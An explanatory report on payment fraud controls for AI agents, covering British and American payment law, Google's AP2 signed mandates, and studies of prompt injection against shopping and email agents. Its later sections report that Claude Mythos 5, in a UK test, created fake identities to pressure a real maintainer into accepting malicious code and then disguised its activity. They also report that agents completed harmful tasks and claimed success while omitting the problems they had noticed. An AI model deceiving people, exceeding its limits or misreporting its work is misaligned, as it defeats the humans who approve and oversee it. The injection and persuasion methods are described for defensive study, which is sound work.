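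The evidence people see also matters. Hossain's experiment shows this best because it changed only the screen. Showing fuller evidence raised refusals of harmful requests from 45% to 76%. Customers in the 2008 bank experiment had the right account number to compare, and they likewise caught most of the larger changes.

The manager with the scaffolding invoice is closer to Li's participants if she approves payments between other jobs, relying on the agent's summary. She is closer to Hossain's if she sets aside time to review ten unusual payments along with their history, except that nearly all of her requests will be legitimate.

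None of the three experiments put participants' own money at risk. People might check more carefully if it were, and several of Tang's participants didn't want an agent to spend for them, one explaining, "Because it's my money." The sessions lasted between 20 minutes and an hour, so they can't show how closely someone reads after six months with an agent that has never been wrong. Li and colleagues had 53 participants from business and finance, but none of the experiments tested professional payment staff on payments. Such staff know what a normal invoice looks like and, unlike the participants, can phone the supplier. But they also approve far more requests and seldom see a fraudulent one.

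## Valid approval of the wrong payment: deceived payers and signed agent mandates

The people in these experiments lost no money by approving the wrong thing. When someone approves the wrong payment in real life, who bears the loss depends partly on whether the law treats the approval as valid. It often does, even if a criminal obtained the approval by deceit.

### The customer who confirmed twice

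In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023) recounts that the couple visited a branch for each of two payments, believing they were moving the money to "safe accounts". On the first visit her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before sending each payment, and both times she confirmed that she had requested it and wanted to go ahead.

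This was authorised push payment fraud. Barclays had in effect made a callback and reached the right person, but the call could confirm only that she had made the request. She would have said yes whether or not the accounts were safe, so the bank could not detect the fraud from her answer.

Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that a bank must not carry out an instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding the customer. The Court of Appeal accepted this in principle, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in July 2023. It held that a bank must carry out a customer's instruction promptly if the account is in credit, and that the wisdom of the payment is not the bank's concern. Refusing Mrs Philipp's instruction would have breached the bank's duty to her.

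Earlier cases had required banks to stop and ask, but in those someone else, such as a company officer, gave the instruction on the customer's behalf. That person has no authority to defraud the customer, so a fraudulent instruction isn't the customer's. A bank with reasonable grounds for suspicion must therefore check with the customer before paying. Mrs Philipp gave the instruction herself, so Barclays didn't need to check that it was hers. The court did let her pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money.

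*Philipp* involved no AI agent, so it leaves open how this distinction applies to one. If a court treated the agent's tool call as the finance manager's own instruction, an English bank would normally have to pay. If it treated the agent like an employee with limited authority, a suspicious bank would have to ask the manager first. But the older cases concern people who cheat the customer they act for, and an agent that acts on a false invoice isn't trying to cheat anyone.

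### Compulsory reimbursement in Britain

The Supreme Court said that Parliament and regulators should decide who bears such losses. Two weeks earlier, Parliament had ordered a compulsory reimbursement scheme, which took effect on 7 October 2024. It covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that a criminal deceives into paying another UK account. A building firm with its own finance department would probably be too large to qualify.

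The customer's bank must repay up to £85,000 per claim, a cap that the regulator cut from £415,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. It can deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who took too little care, for example by ignoring a warning. The bank that received the stolen money pays half of the repayment. If a customer loses £10,000 and her bank deducts the full £100, she gets £9,900 and each bank pays £4,950.

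The scheme wouldn't have helped Mrs Philipp, because it excludes international payments. If her money had stayed in Britain, the cap would have limited a single claim to about 12% of what she lost.

Victims recover much more than before, though the published rates differ because they measure different things. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money in reimbursable claims, between October 2024 and March 2026. That rate excludes claims that firms rejected. Frontier Economics also counts scams outside the reimbursement scheme, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and finds that repayment rose from 54% to 65% of losses. Rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they record scams differently. The regulator plans to consult on more consistent treatment before the end of 2026 (*Payment fraud falls by £73m following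 PSR reimbursement scheme*).

The scheme also gave receiving banks a reason to look for criminals among their own customers. Rates of incoming fraud fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms where they had been highest before the scheme, and by at most 23% at the five where they had been lowest. High rates tend to fall somewhat by chance, but reductions this large are hard to explain that way. They are evidence that the scheme caused at least part of the 21% fall in comparable scam losses.

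Industry figures seem to contradict this. Losses from authorised push payment fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to Seers, reporting for Reuters, and a further 22% year on year in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The figures differ mainly because the industry counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money moves, and a victim of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it. This delay explains the 2026 increase less easily than the 2025 one, because fewer of the newly closed claims can date from before October 2024.

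Some criminals may also have moved to payments the scheme doesn't cover. Losses to international scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the scheme caused all that rise, the extra losses would offset about half of the £73 million annual reduction that Frontier Economics found.

### Whether refunds make people careless

The main objection to compulsory refunds is that people who expect their money back will take less care. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence against this objection, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard is hard to apply even to customers they consider careless. Better evidence comes from a January 2025 survey, in which only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed. People can't become careless because of a rule they haven't heard of, though this argument will weaken as awareness grows.

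Banks also object that they pay for fraud that begins elsewhere. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, accepts in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that reimbursement has helped victims, but wants social media companies held responsible for scams on their platforms. Splitting the cost between the sending and receiving banks encouraged both to act, and the same reasoning could apply to any other company able to stop a scam. For an agent's payment, that might include the company that built the agent.

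### A right to delay

Reimbursement does not give a bank any more freedom to stop a payment. Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* that a bank could warn a customer about a suspected fraud but generally had to obey a valid instruction. Since 30 October 2024, a bank may hold a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and the hold can last no longer than necessary. Guidance from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, sets the maximum at four business days.

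The power is optional and covers only sterling payments within the UK. It lets the bank delay a payment while it investigates, and gives the customer time to withdraw the payment. But the Philipps might well have defended their payment instead. A bank that uses the delay only to ask the deceived person again will probably get the same answer.

### What American law asks

Under American law, liability for a fraudulent business wire depends more on the bank's security than on whether someone deceived the customer. Under Article 4A, the model law that decided Studco's case, a payment order is effective if the customer authorised it. A business whose employee falls for a false invoice therefore normally bears the loss, as Studco did. According to Seers, Britain is still the only country that makes banks reimburse victims of this kind of fraud.

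If the customer did not authorise the order, who bears the loss usually depends on the security procedure the bank and customer had agreed on. The customer bears it if the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it in good faith, unless the customer can prove that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff or anything else under the customer's control. Otherwise the bank must refund the money. To decide whether a procedure was reasonable, courts consider the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use.

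In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves withdrew about $589,000 from a builder's account. The bank asked security questions for practically every payment, which gave malware on the builder's computers more chances to capture the answers, and it didn't act on its own software's high risk scores. An appeals court found the procedure commercially unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a company had turned down its bank's offer of dual approval, and another appeals court left it to bear the $440,000 loss. A firm that lets an agent make payments should think carefully before it declines a safeguard its bank offers.

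### How AP2 records consent

Payment systems were designed on the assumption that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). If an agent buys instead, the merchant and the bank need other evidence that the user agreed. Google published AP2 in 2025 to provide that evidence. It sets rules for creating and checking mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

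Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how a purchase works when the user is present:

1. The user asks a shopping agent for something, and the agent fills a cart at a merchant.
2. The merchant signs the checkout, which fixes the goods and the price.
3. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment.
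4. A trusted display, which AP2 calls a "trusted surface", shows the user both mandates. No language model runs this screen. If the user agrees, the system signs the mandates with the user's credential or with a key held by the company that provides the agent.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token limited to this checkout.
6. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches what it signed, and its payment processor collects the money. The merchant and processor then issue receipts.

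Both mandates contain the same digest of the signed checkout, so changing an item or a price afterwards makes the check fail. AP2 in effect applies dynamic linking to the whole cart.

Version 0.1 of AP2 mainly covered purchases made with the user present, and used separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added rules for purchases made while the user is away and defences against using a mandate twice. Each of its two types of mandate has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which covers one finished purchase.

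| Mandate | What it records | Who authorises it | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Checkout | What the user wants, and any conditions | The user | Merchant |
| Closed Checkout | One finished cart | The user, or the agent if the user is away | Merchant |
| Open Payment | Limits such as a budget or permitted payees | The user | Credential provider |
| Closed Payment | One amount for one checkout | The user, or the agent if the user is away | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network involved |

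If the user will be away, she approves the open mandates first. They name her agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The agent later finds the goods, creates the closed mandates and signs them with the matching secret key. Before accepting a purchase, the merchant and the credential provider check the signatures and check that the purchase falls within the user's limits.

### A purchase with a limit and a merchant list

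Suppose the building firm's manager asks an agent to buy ten safety harnesses for no more than $900 in total from either of two suppliers, Northgate or Ridley. She signs open mandates that set this limit and name both suppliers, then goes to a meeting. Northgate sells a suitable set for $840.

| What the agent presents | Result |
| --- | --- |
| $840 to Northgate for the suitable set | Accepted |
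| $960 to Northgate | Rejected, because it is over the limit |
| $700 to an unlisted shop | Rejected, because the payee isn't on the list |
| The mandate for the $840 cart, attached to a different cart | Rejected, because the digests differ |
| $895 to Northgate for a dearer set, because its website falsely said the cheaper one was discontinued | Accepted |

The last purchase costs the firm $55 more than necessary, and it passes every check. The merchant and the credential provider can tell that an authorised key signed the mandates, that the mandates match the cart, and that the price and payee are within the limits, but not why the agent chose that set.

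The limits still matter a great deal, because without them the same false statement could have led to a much larger purchase or a payment to a stranger. The firm can lose at most $900 on this purchase, and a thief would have to be one of the two suppliers or work through one.

### What the security studies found

Three studies in 2026 tested how text from a merchant or user can influence an agent before anyone signs. In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta built a shopping agent on version 0.1 and asked it for basketball shoes. When they planted instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the choice clearly contradicted the user's requirements. In ten further trials, a malicious user tried to obtain another customer's data and succeeded twice. The study covered one task and one model, and a user who saw the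 ranking could still have rejected the product. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside text before the model reads it and using software other than the model to check access to sensitive data.

In August, Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high, assuming no additional defences. No complete public AP2 system existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need a spending limit of up to $80, and a badly updated part of the agent accepts this. The agent then drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The user sees the ceiling and the lack of a payee restriction on the screen, where both are described as room for checkout costs. The user approves, and the merchant charges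 $80.

The display in this scenario hides nothing, so the attack depends on the user believing the explanation. Aviv and colleagues assume she does and didn't test this on people, but customers in the 2008 bank experiment overlooked cruder changes. The researchers propose fixed rules outside the model, so that the defence doesn't rely on her noticing. The rules would refuse any ceiling above the amount she originally stated, and any mandate without a payee restriction unless she had explicitly agreed to leave the payee open. The screen would also show the exact maximum.

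In September, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested Google's sample software for version 0.2 by planting text in product listings, with three aims.

| What the text tried to achieve | Successful trials |
| --- | --- |
| Make the agent look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 |
| Make the signed cart differ from what the merchant had displayed | 56% of 50 |
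| Make the agent recommend a dearer product through a false factual claim | 73.3% of 90 |

These rates come from small, cheap models and from the last of several rounds of rewriting the attacks. The first attack succeeded only 32% of the time with its original wording. The third result measures recommendations, which a user who is present could still decline.

The third attack, a false claim that a product is out of stock, is the hardest to stop because it contains no instruction, only information that a shopping agent should consider. Across 17 Google models, acceptance rates ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, and some of the more capable models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the claim 41.1% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted it only 1.2% of the time, often because it checked with the merchant or suggested another option. Models can evidently learn to verify such claims, and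 newer ones may do it more reliably, but a payment protocol has to work with whichever model a user's agent runs.

Louck and colleagues propose a set of checks outside the model, called A-VIP. One prevents the agent from choosing whose payment methods to look up. Another compares every line of the cart with the listing the merchant displayed. In their tests, these checks stopped the first two attacks without blocking any honest purchases. The checks rejected none of the 68 carts from the third attack, because each contained a real product at its advertised price.

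For that attack, A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. This flagged all 68 carts, though a confirmation request protects only users who read it. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a more expensive product that came without a budget, but none of the eight that included one. A budget prevents the interruption because the user has already agreed to spend that much, which is also why the $895 harnesses would go through without confirmation.

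According to all three studies, signatures protect a transaction from changes after signing, but planted text can influence the agent's choice before then. The mandate then accurately records a choice the user wouldn't have made.

### The designers' answer

AP2's designers don't claim to prevent this. Their security document, as Louck and colleagues quote it, says that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every model and agent as a potential attacker. The designers rely on limits to contain the damage, a trusted display to obtain informed consent, and signed records to settle disputes.

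The payee list and price ceiling work well against some attacks. Louck and colleagues applied them to carts that planted text had already corrupted. The list blocked all 634 payments redirected to another merchant, and a ceiling set at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated prices. But all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item passed, because the total hadn't changed. The sample agent for purchases with the user present left the limits empty, so a developer who copies it has to add them to get any of this protection.

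If a merchant ships the wrong goods or charges the wrong sum, the signed checkout proves it. But if the manager says that a false stock notice misled her agent, the mandate is evidence against her, because it shows that she authorised purchases up to $900 from Northgate. The mandate doesn't include the notice, so someone would have to keep a copy of the page as the agent read it to support her complaint. A-VIP's record of each displayed listing is a step towards this, though it was designed to check prices and items.

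Mrs Philipp was in much the same position. Barclays could prove that she had visited the branch and confirmed both payments on the phone, and this evidence defeated her main claim. In both cases the record of consent is genuine but omits the false belief behind it. Mrs Philipp held the false belief herself, whereas the manager whose agent bought the harnesses may never have seen the statement that misled the agent.

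### Who loses when an agent pays wrongly

The law on who repays an AI agent's misdirected payment is unsettled in late 2026. The FCA updated its guidance in November for companies whose AI agents may be providing regulated financial services, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026). That guidance helps determine which companies need to be regulated, but not who repays. AP2 doesn't settle repayment either, because it doesn't change how card networks and issuers process payments. A card purchase through AP2 still comes under the card network's dispute rules, and a bank transfer under the law on transfers.

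| What went wrong | UK consumer, domestic bank transfer | US business, wire transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal deceived the customer into paying | The two banks usually repay up to £85,000 | The business normally bears the loss |
| A thief paid without the customer's authority | The bank normally refunds the money | Depends mainly on the agreed security procedure |
| A criminal misled the customer's AI agent | Unclear | Unclear, but probably the business if the agent passed the agreed procedure |

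The British scheme covers a consumer who is deceived into authorising a payment. If someone uses planted text to deceive her agent while she is asleep, it isn't obvious that she was deceived, or that she authorised that particular payment. The claim over the overpriced harnesses would be weaker still, even if a consumer had bought them, because the buyer got real goods at the advertised price and the scheme excludes disputes about the terms of a sale.

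In the United States, a compromised agent that uses a firm's bank login would probably pass whatever security procedure the firm and the bank had agreed. The firm could try to prove that the criminal did not get in through its staff or systems, but an agent connected to the company inbox looks very much like part of those systems. Federal law gives consumers stronger protection against unauthorised transfers, but generally not when they gave the person who made the transfer access to their account. It is unclear how courts would apply that exception to software.

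### Limits, delays and holds

Firms that can't be sure of a refund can at least reduce what they stand to lose. Suppose a firm limits payments to any new account to d dollars per business day, holds the first payment for h business days, and sends nothing else to that account until the hold ends. If someone notices the fraud after t business days, the loss is at most

d × max(0, t − h)

If payments are limited to $5,000 a day and held for four days, a fraud that someone notices after two days costs nothing, because all the payments can still be stopped. A fraud that goes unnoticed for seven weeks, or 35 business days, costs up to $155,000, which is the daily limit multiplied by the 31 days of payments already released.

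The earlier cases suggest how often a four-day hold on payments to new accounts might help:

| Fraud | When someone noticed | Effect of a four-business-day hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medidata | Two days after the first request | Would have saved the money |
| Bangladesh Bank | Within four days, including a weekend | Would probably have saved the money |
| Arup | After about a week of transfers | Might have saved the later transfers |
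| Studco | After about seven weeks | Too short, unless someone had used it to phone the supplier |

These famous frauds are not a representative sample, and criminals who knew about the hold would work harder to keep their victims quiet until it ended. Frontier Economics lists payment holds among the controls that British banks strengthened, but doesn't estimate how much fraud they prevented. It found that stronger controls had made some payments slower or more awkward, with little sign of wider harm.

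A firm can choose to hold every first payment, which goes further than the British power to delay because that power requires grounds for suspicion. In the earlier example, ten of the agent's 500 payments went to unfamiliar accounts, so the hold would delay only 2% of payments. The firm should apply it to new account numbers as well as new names, because Studco's thieves used the name of a supplier that Studco had been paying for years. The firm also needs to keep the daily limit in place for a while after the hold ends, or a criminal could start with a small invoice and follow it with a large one.

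These controls work the same way whether a criminal fooled the clerk, the manager or the agent, but they depend on who can change the settings. The $48,200 scaffolding payment far exceeds the $5,000 limit, so an honest supplier with a new bank account would wait about 14 business days for the full amount, including the four-day hold, unless the manager could lift the limit. She could do so once her clerk had phoned the supplier. The agent should not be able to lift it, because a compromised agent would do that first.

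## What changes when the requester is a model

Payment limits and holds work on AI agents because they don't depend on who is asking. Most other fraud checks rely on assumptions about the requester. Five of these assumptions need testing for agents, although some were never quite true of people either.

### Premise 1: there is an honest person to call

A callback works when the person called is honest and knows the right answer. The scaffolding supplier's bookkeeper knows her company's account number, and the clerk can still phone her if an agent prepares the payment. But the agent's request for approval is separate, and the person behind it is the finance manager, who is also the approver. If payment software phoned the finance manager to ask whether she had told the agent to pay the June scaffolding invoice, she would say yes whether the account belonged to the supplier or to a criminal.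 Barclays' calls to Mrs Philipp failed for the same reason.

Such a call would still catch overreach. If the agent had also prepared payments for two other invoices, the manager would say she had never asked for them. But she couldn't vouch for details the agent had filled in.

She could question the agent instead, but it would answer from the same email that misled it. It may also leave out a problem it has already identified. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which they could see the harm only by combining facts from different pages. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

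General-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When asked directly about the same pages, the models flagged the harm. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80% of its harmful runs, but went ahead and then reported success without mentioning it. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but in three of five configurations they left at least a third of the harmless tasks unfinished.

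These results suggest that a fresh copy of the model, given the relevant pages and a direct question, could catch some of the agent's oversights. It would help less against fraud. Every page in the study was truthful, whereas a fresh copy checking a fraudulent request would read the same false email as the agent and wouldn't know the supplier's real account number either.

The manager's original instruction is a more promising substitute for the honest person. She gave it before the agent opened the email, so the criminal couldn't have influenced it, and software can compare each tool call with it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested how well agents keep to such instructions. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request the user had authorised and another she hadn't, such as confirming a commitment to an outside vendor.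 Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user had also said outside communication needed her sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

An explicit instruction is a good independent record of what the user wants. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that people usually delegate in casual, ambiguous language. "Pay the June scaffolding invoice," for example, doesn't specify where the money should go. A clearer version would be "pay it to the account in last year's contract, and ask me if the invoice gives a different one." Even an explicit instruction covers only the questions the user thought of in advance.

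### Premise 2: fraud means a false identity

A compromised agent is the firm's real agent, with valid credentials and a changed purpose. The closest equivalents in human fraud are a supplier's mailbox that a criminal has taken over and an employee who has started to steal.

| | Taken-over mailbox | Dishonest employee | Compromised agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What has changed | Who is writing | The employee's aims | What the agent is trying to do |
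| How long it lasts | Until the supplier regains control | Often until someone finds out | As long as the planted text stays in what the agent reads or stores |
| How to restore trust | Secure the account | Usually impossible | Restart the agent without the planted text |
| Who else it affects | The supplier's contacts | Colleagues who collude | Possibly every agent that reads the same text |

Comparing an agent to an employee is useful because firms don't rely on identity checks to catch dishonest staff. Many firms separate duties, so that whoever changes a supplier's bank details can't also prepare the payment. A firm can divide an agent's permissions in the same way. But if two agents do the two jobs and both read the same email, the separation helps less than it does with clerks. One sentence in the email could redirect both agents, while an honest clerk doesn't become dishonest by reading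 a dishonest colleague's mail.

Criminals still use false identities, but now they use them to deceive the agent. In the attack that worked most often for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, an email included a forged earlier message from the user, and the agent treated it as her instruction. The request it then sent really did come from the agent, but was based on the forgery. Identity checks are still worth having, provided the firm applies them to the messages the agent receives as well as the requests it sends.

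### Premise 3: fraud leaves signs

Fraud training teaches people to look for an odd tone, unusual haste or a strange address. An agent's one-line summary usually removes these signs before the manager sees the request, so the agent or some other software has to find them.

Software is poor at detecting false claims of authority that sound ordinary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed an authority that the user hadn't given, for instance that company policy had "pre-authorized" her email assistant to send acknowledgements. The other said only that an automated reply would be fine. They tested two prompt injection detectors on both versions. A detector's AUROC score is the chance that it rates an email with the false claim as more suspicious than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and the two detectors scored 0.43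 and 0.59.

Training a model to resist prompt injection didn't stop it from sending unrequested replies either. Users asked an agent built on the LLaMA model only to summarise their email, but it replied to 54% of the emails that contained a false claim and 50% of those that didn't. A version trained to resist injection replied to 88% and 85%. Neither version sent anything in response to separate, cruder injections, so the training may have taught the model to recognise a style of attack rather than to respect the limits of its instructions.

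The researchers then had a second model rewrite the emails in three separate tries of up to 15 attempts each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly sent a reply to 0.67% of the original emails. After the rewriting, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases. The same rewritten emails also misled GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

A criminal might succeed less often than the attacking model did, because that model could read the target's standing instructions and learn from each failure. But if the firm's agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, a criminal can privately test many versions of an email before sending one, which is harder to do with a particular clerk.

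Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no amount of careful reading can fully solve the problem. Suppose the supplier's email says that the firm's director approved the new account on Tuesday. Perhaps she did, or perhaps a criminal made it up, and the agent has no evidence that would tell the two cases apart. Whatever policy the agent follows, it must pay with the same probability p in both. It blocks the honest payment with probability 1 − p and sends the fraudulent one with probability p, so its two error rates always add up to

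(1 − p) + p = 1

Making the agent more cautious reduces one error and increases the other by the same amount. Only new evidence, such as the director's own answer, can reduce both. The proof doesn't show that indistinguishable cases always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify.

This argument applies as much to a clerk who has no telephone as to a language model. The Medidata emails seemed ordinary enough to deceive three people, so the premise was already unreliable. That is why firms need callbacks as well as training.

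Newer models are getting harder to fool. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 4.6's result of 0.67% also looked good until the attacker began adapting.

Software can also look for signs that don't depend on wording. An account number that isn't in the contract is suspicious however the email is worded. A forged message from the manager won't appear in the firm's record of the messages she sent, so a simple search can expose it. Each check covers only some claims, and someone still has to verify the rest by phone.

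### Premise 4: a second reviewer is independent

Some firms may want another AI model to review the agent's requests. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model could talk another into approving something it should refuse. The reviewing model had a written policy and judged a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report, each of which gave it grounds for refusal. The researchers told the requesting model to win approval by persuasion, false claims or coercion, and each model could send up to four messages.

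| Method assigned to the requesting model | Rise in approvals from assigning it | Rise when the model used it as instructed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims | 31 percentage points | 36 percentage points |
| Persuasion | 19 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
| Coercion | 6 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

Coercion had less effect partly because some models refused to use it. In 80% of the rejections that followed a threat, the reviewer identified the threat as coercion and usually said the threat had no bearing on its decision. False claims were harder to resist because the reviewer often couldn't check them. In the code reviews, the requesting model made claims about how the finished software would run, such as what traffic would reach it, and the reviewer repeated them as fact.

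These figures probably overstate the effect of the lies. The requesting model could keep arguing after a rejection, while in the comparison runs the reviewer's first decision was final, so some of the increase may come from the extra chances. The methods also overlapped, since 57% of the persuasion attempts contained a false claim even though the researchers had forbidden false claims.

A reviewer can also share the agent's weaknesses without the agent influencing it. If both run on the same model and read the same email, they are like approvers who rely on the same source, and adding more such reviewers helps little. Choosing a reviewer from another company gives limited protection. The emails that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 also fooled GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time. If each model were fooled as often when reviewing as when acting, GPT-5.4 would stop about 37% of these attacks and Gemini 3 Pro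 about 7%.

A model's favouritism towards its own kind is a smaller concern, at least for some models. Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated work higher when it was labelled as Claude's. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, an older model measurably did, while two newer ones favoured such work by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Human reviewers aren't independent by default either, as the Medidata approvals showed, and in one respect AI reviewers are easier to isolate. A firm can't easily stop two managers from discussing a payment, but it can block all messages from the agent to a reviewing model. Anthropic's auto mode already withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer, and the 15 models that Kodathala and colleagues tested refused almost every attack when they saw the actual tool call. A reviewer that reads only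 the contract and the tool call, with no messages from the agent or the supplier, can be more independent than a director who has just heard the manager's opinion.

### Premise 5: the requester does not work on the approver

The thief in the Medidata fraud deceived Evans, who passed the request on in good faith to the two colleagues who approved the wire. Dual approval assumes that a clerk who passes on a false request is honestly mistaken and isn't trying to manipulate the next person.

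In July 2026, an AI model tried to manipulate someone whose approval it needed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. Such projects have a maintainer who decides which changes to accept, much as a manager decides which payments to approve.

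According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. As at Arup, one source posed as several people, but here no criminal was behind it and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone.

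AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

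The model may have treated its target as part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it reasoning that the website hosting the project was "genuinely real", but it apparently still concluded that the developers belonged to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this mistake mattered by replaying the run from just before the attack. They simulated the responses so that nobody could be hurt, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

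With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. An approver therefore can't rely on an agent's good answers about a plan to predict how it will behave.

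The incident is very different from an agent pressuring its own manager to approve a payment. AISI had switched off safeguards that publicly released models normally have, allowed open internet access and, in some runs, mistakenly given instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules. It found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Constantin reports that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays, although Järviniemi and colleagues think Anthropic's Opus 5.5 may have improved partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

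The human approver also made the right decision, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. For ordinary payments, a compromised agent that follows a criminal's instructions to mislead the manager is probably a bigger risk than an agent that manipulates her unprompted. Limiting what the agent can say to her while she decides helps with both.

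### Refusing a machine

In other ways an agent is easier to control than a human requester. The Ferrari executive risked offending his real boss, but an agent has no rank and won't retaliate if a manager refuses its request. She can ask for evidence every time without seeming to accuse anyone. A colleague might also want an explanation for a four-day hold, which an agent doesn't need because the hold is a setting.

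The firm can also prevent the agent from arguing. When the maintainer cautioned Mythos 5 in the UK incident, it replied, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to Constantin. An approval screen with fixed fields for the payee, account and amount leaves no space for such a complaint. The screen can't stop a criminal from phoning the manager, but it keeps the agent from adding to the pressure.

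Software can also make a refusal final. The requesting models in the experiment by Smith and colleagues could try again after each rejection, and people who supervise agents have seen them try to carry out a refused action another way. A payment system can block all further payments to the same account until a person reopens the case, so the manager has to refuse only once.

Some social pressure returns when the agent passes on a message from a person. If the screen shows a message that the chief executive needs the payment by noon, the manager may feel she is refusing him rather than the software. The screen should therefore leave out claims about who wants the payment unless the system has verified them. The manager also has a practical reason to approve, because she is responsible for the invoice and an unpaid supplier will complain to her rather than to the agent.

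### Recording everything the requester saw

A firm can record every document an agent opens, every tool call it makes and every result, whereas it can rarely reconstruct everything a clerk read and heard before making a payment. If the $48,200 goes missing, an investigator can use the agent's records to find out whether it ever opened last year's contract and which email supplied the new account number.

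Zhou and colleagues used records like these to rule out the innocent explanation that agents had not opened the page with the decisive fact. The servers logged each page they sent, and these logs showed that agents had opened that page in at least 99.3% of runs. The agents' own reports claimed success and would not have revealed this. A firm should similarly base its log on records from the services the agent uses, because a compromised agent can write a false account of its work.

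Reviewers can search these records on a scale that no audit of human staff could match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

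That search also shows how a review of logs can miss an incident. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access. The incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. A firm that took seven months to discover a stolen payment would have little chance of recovering the money.

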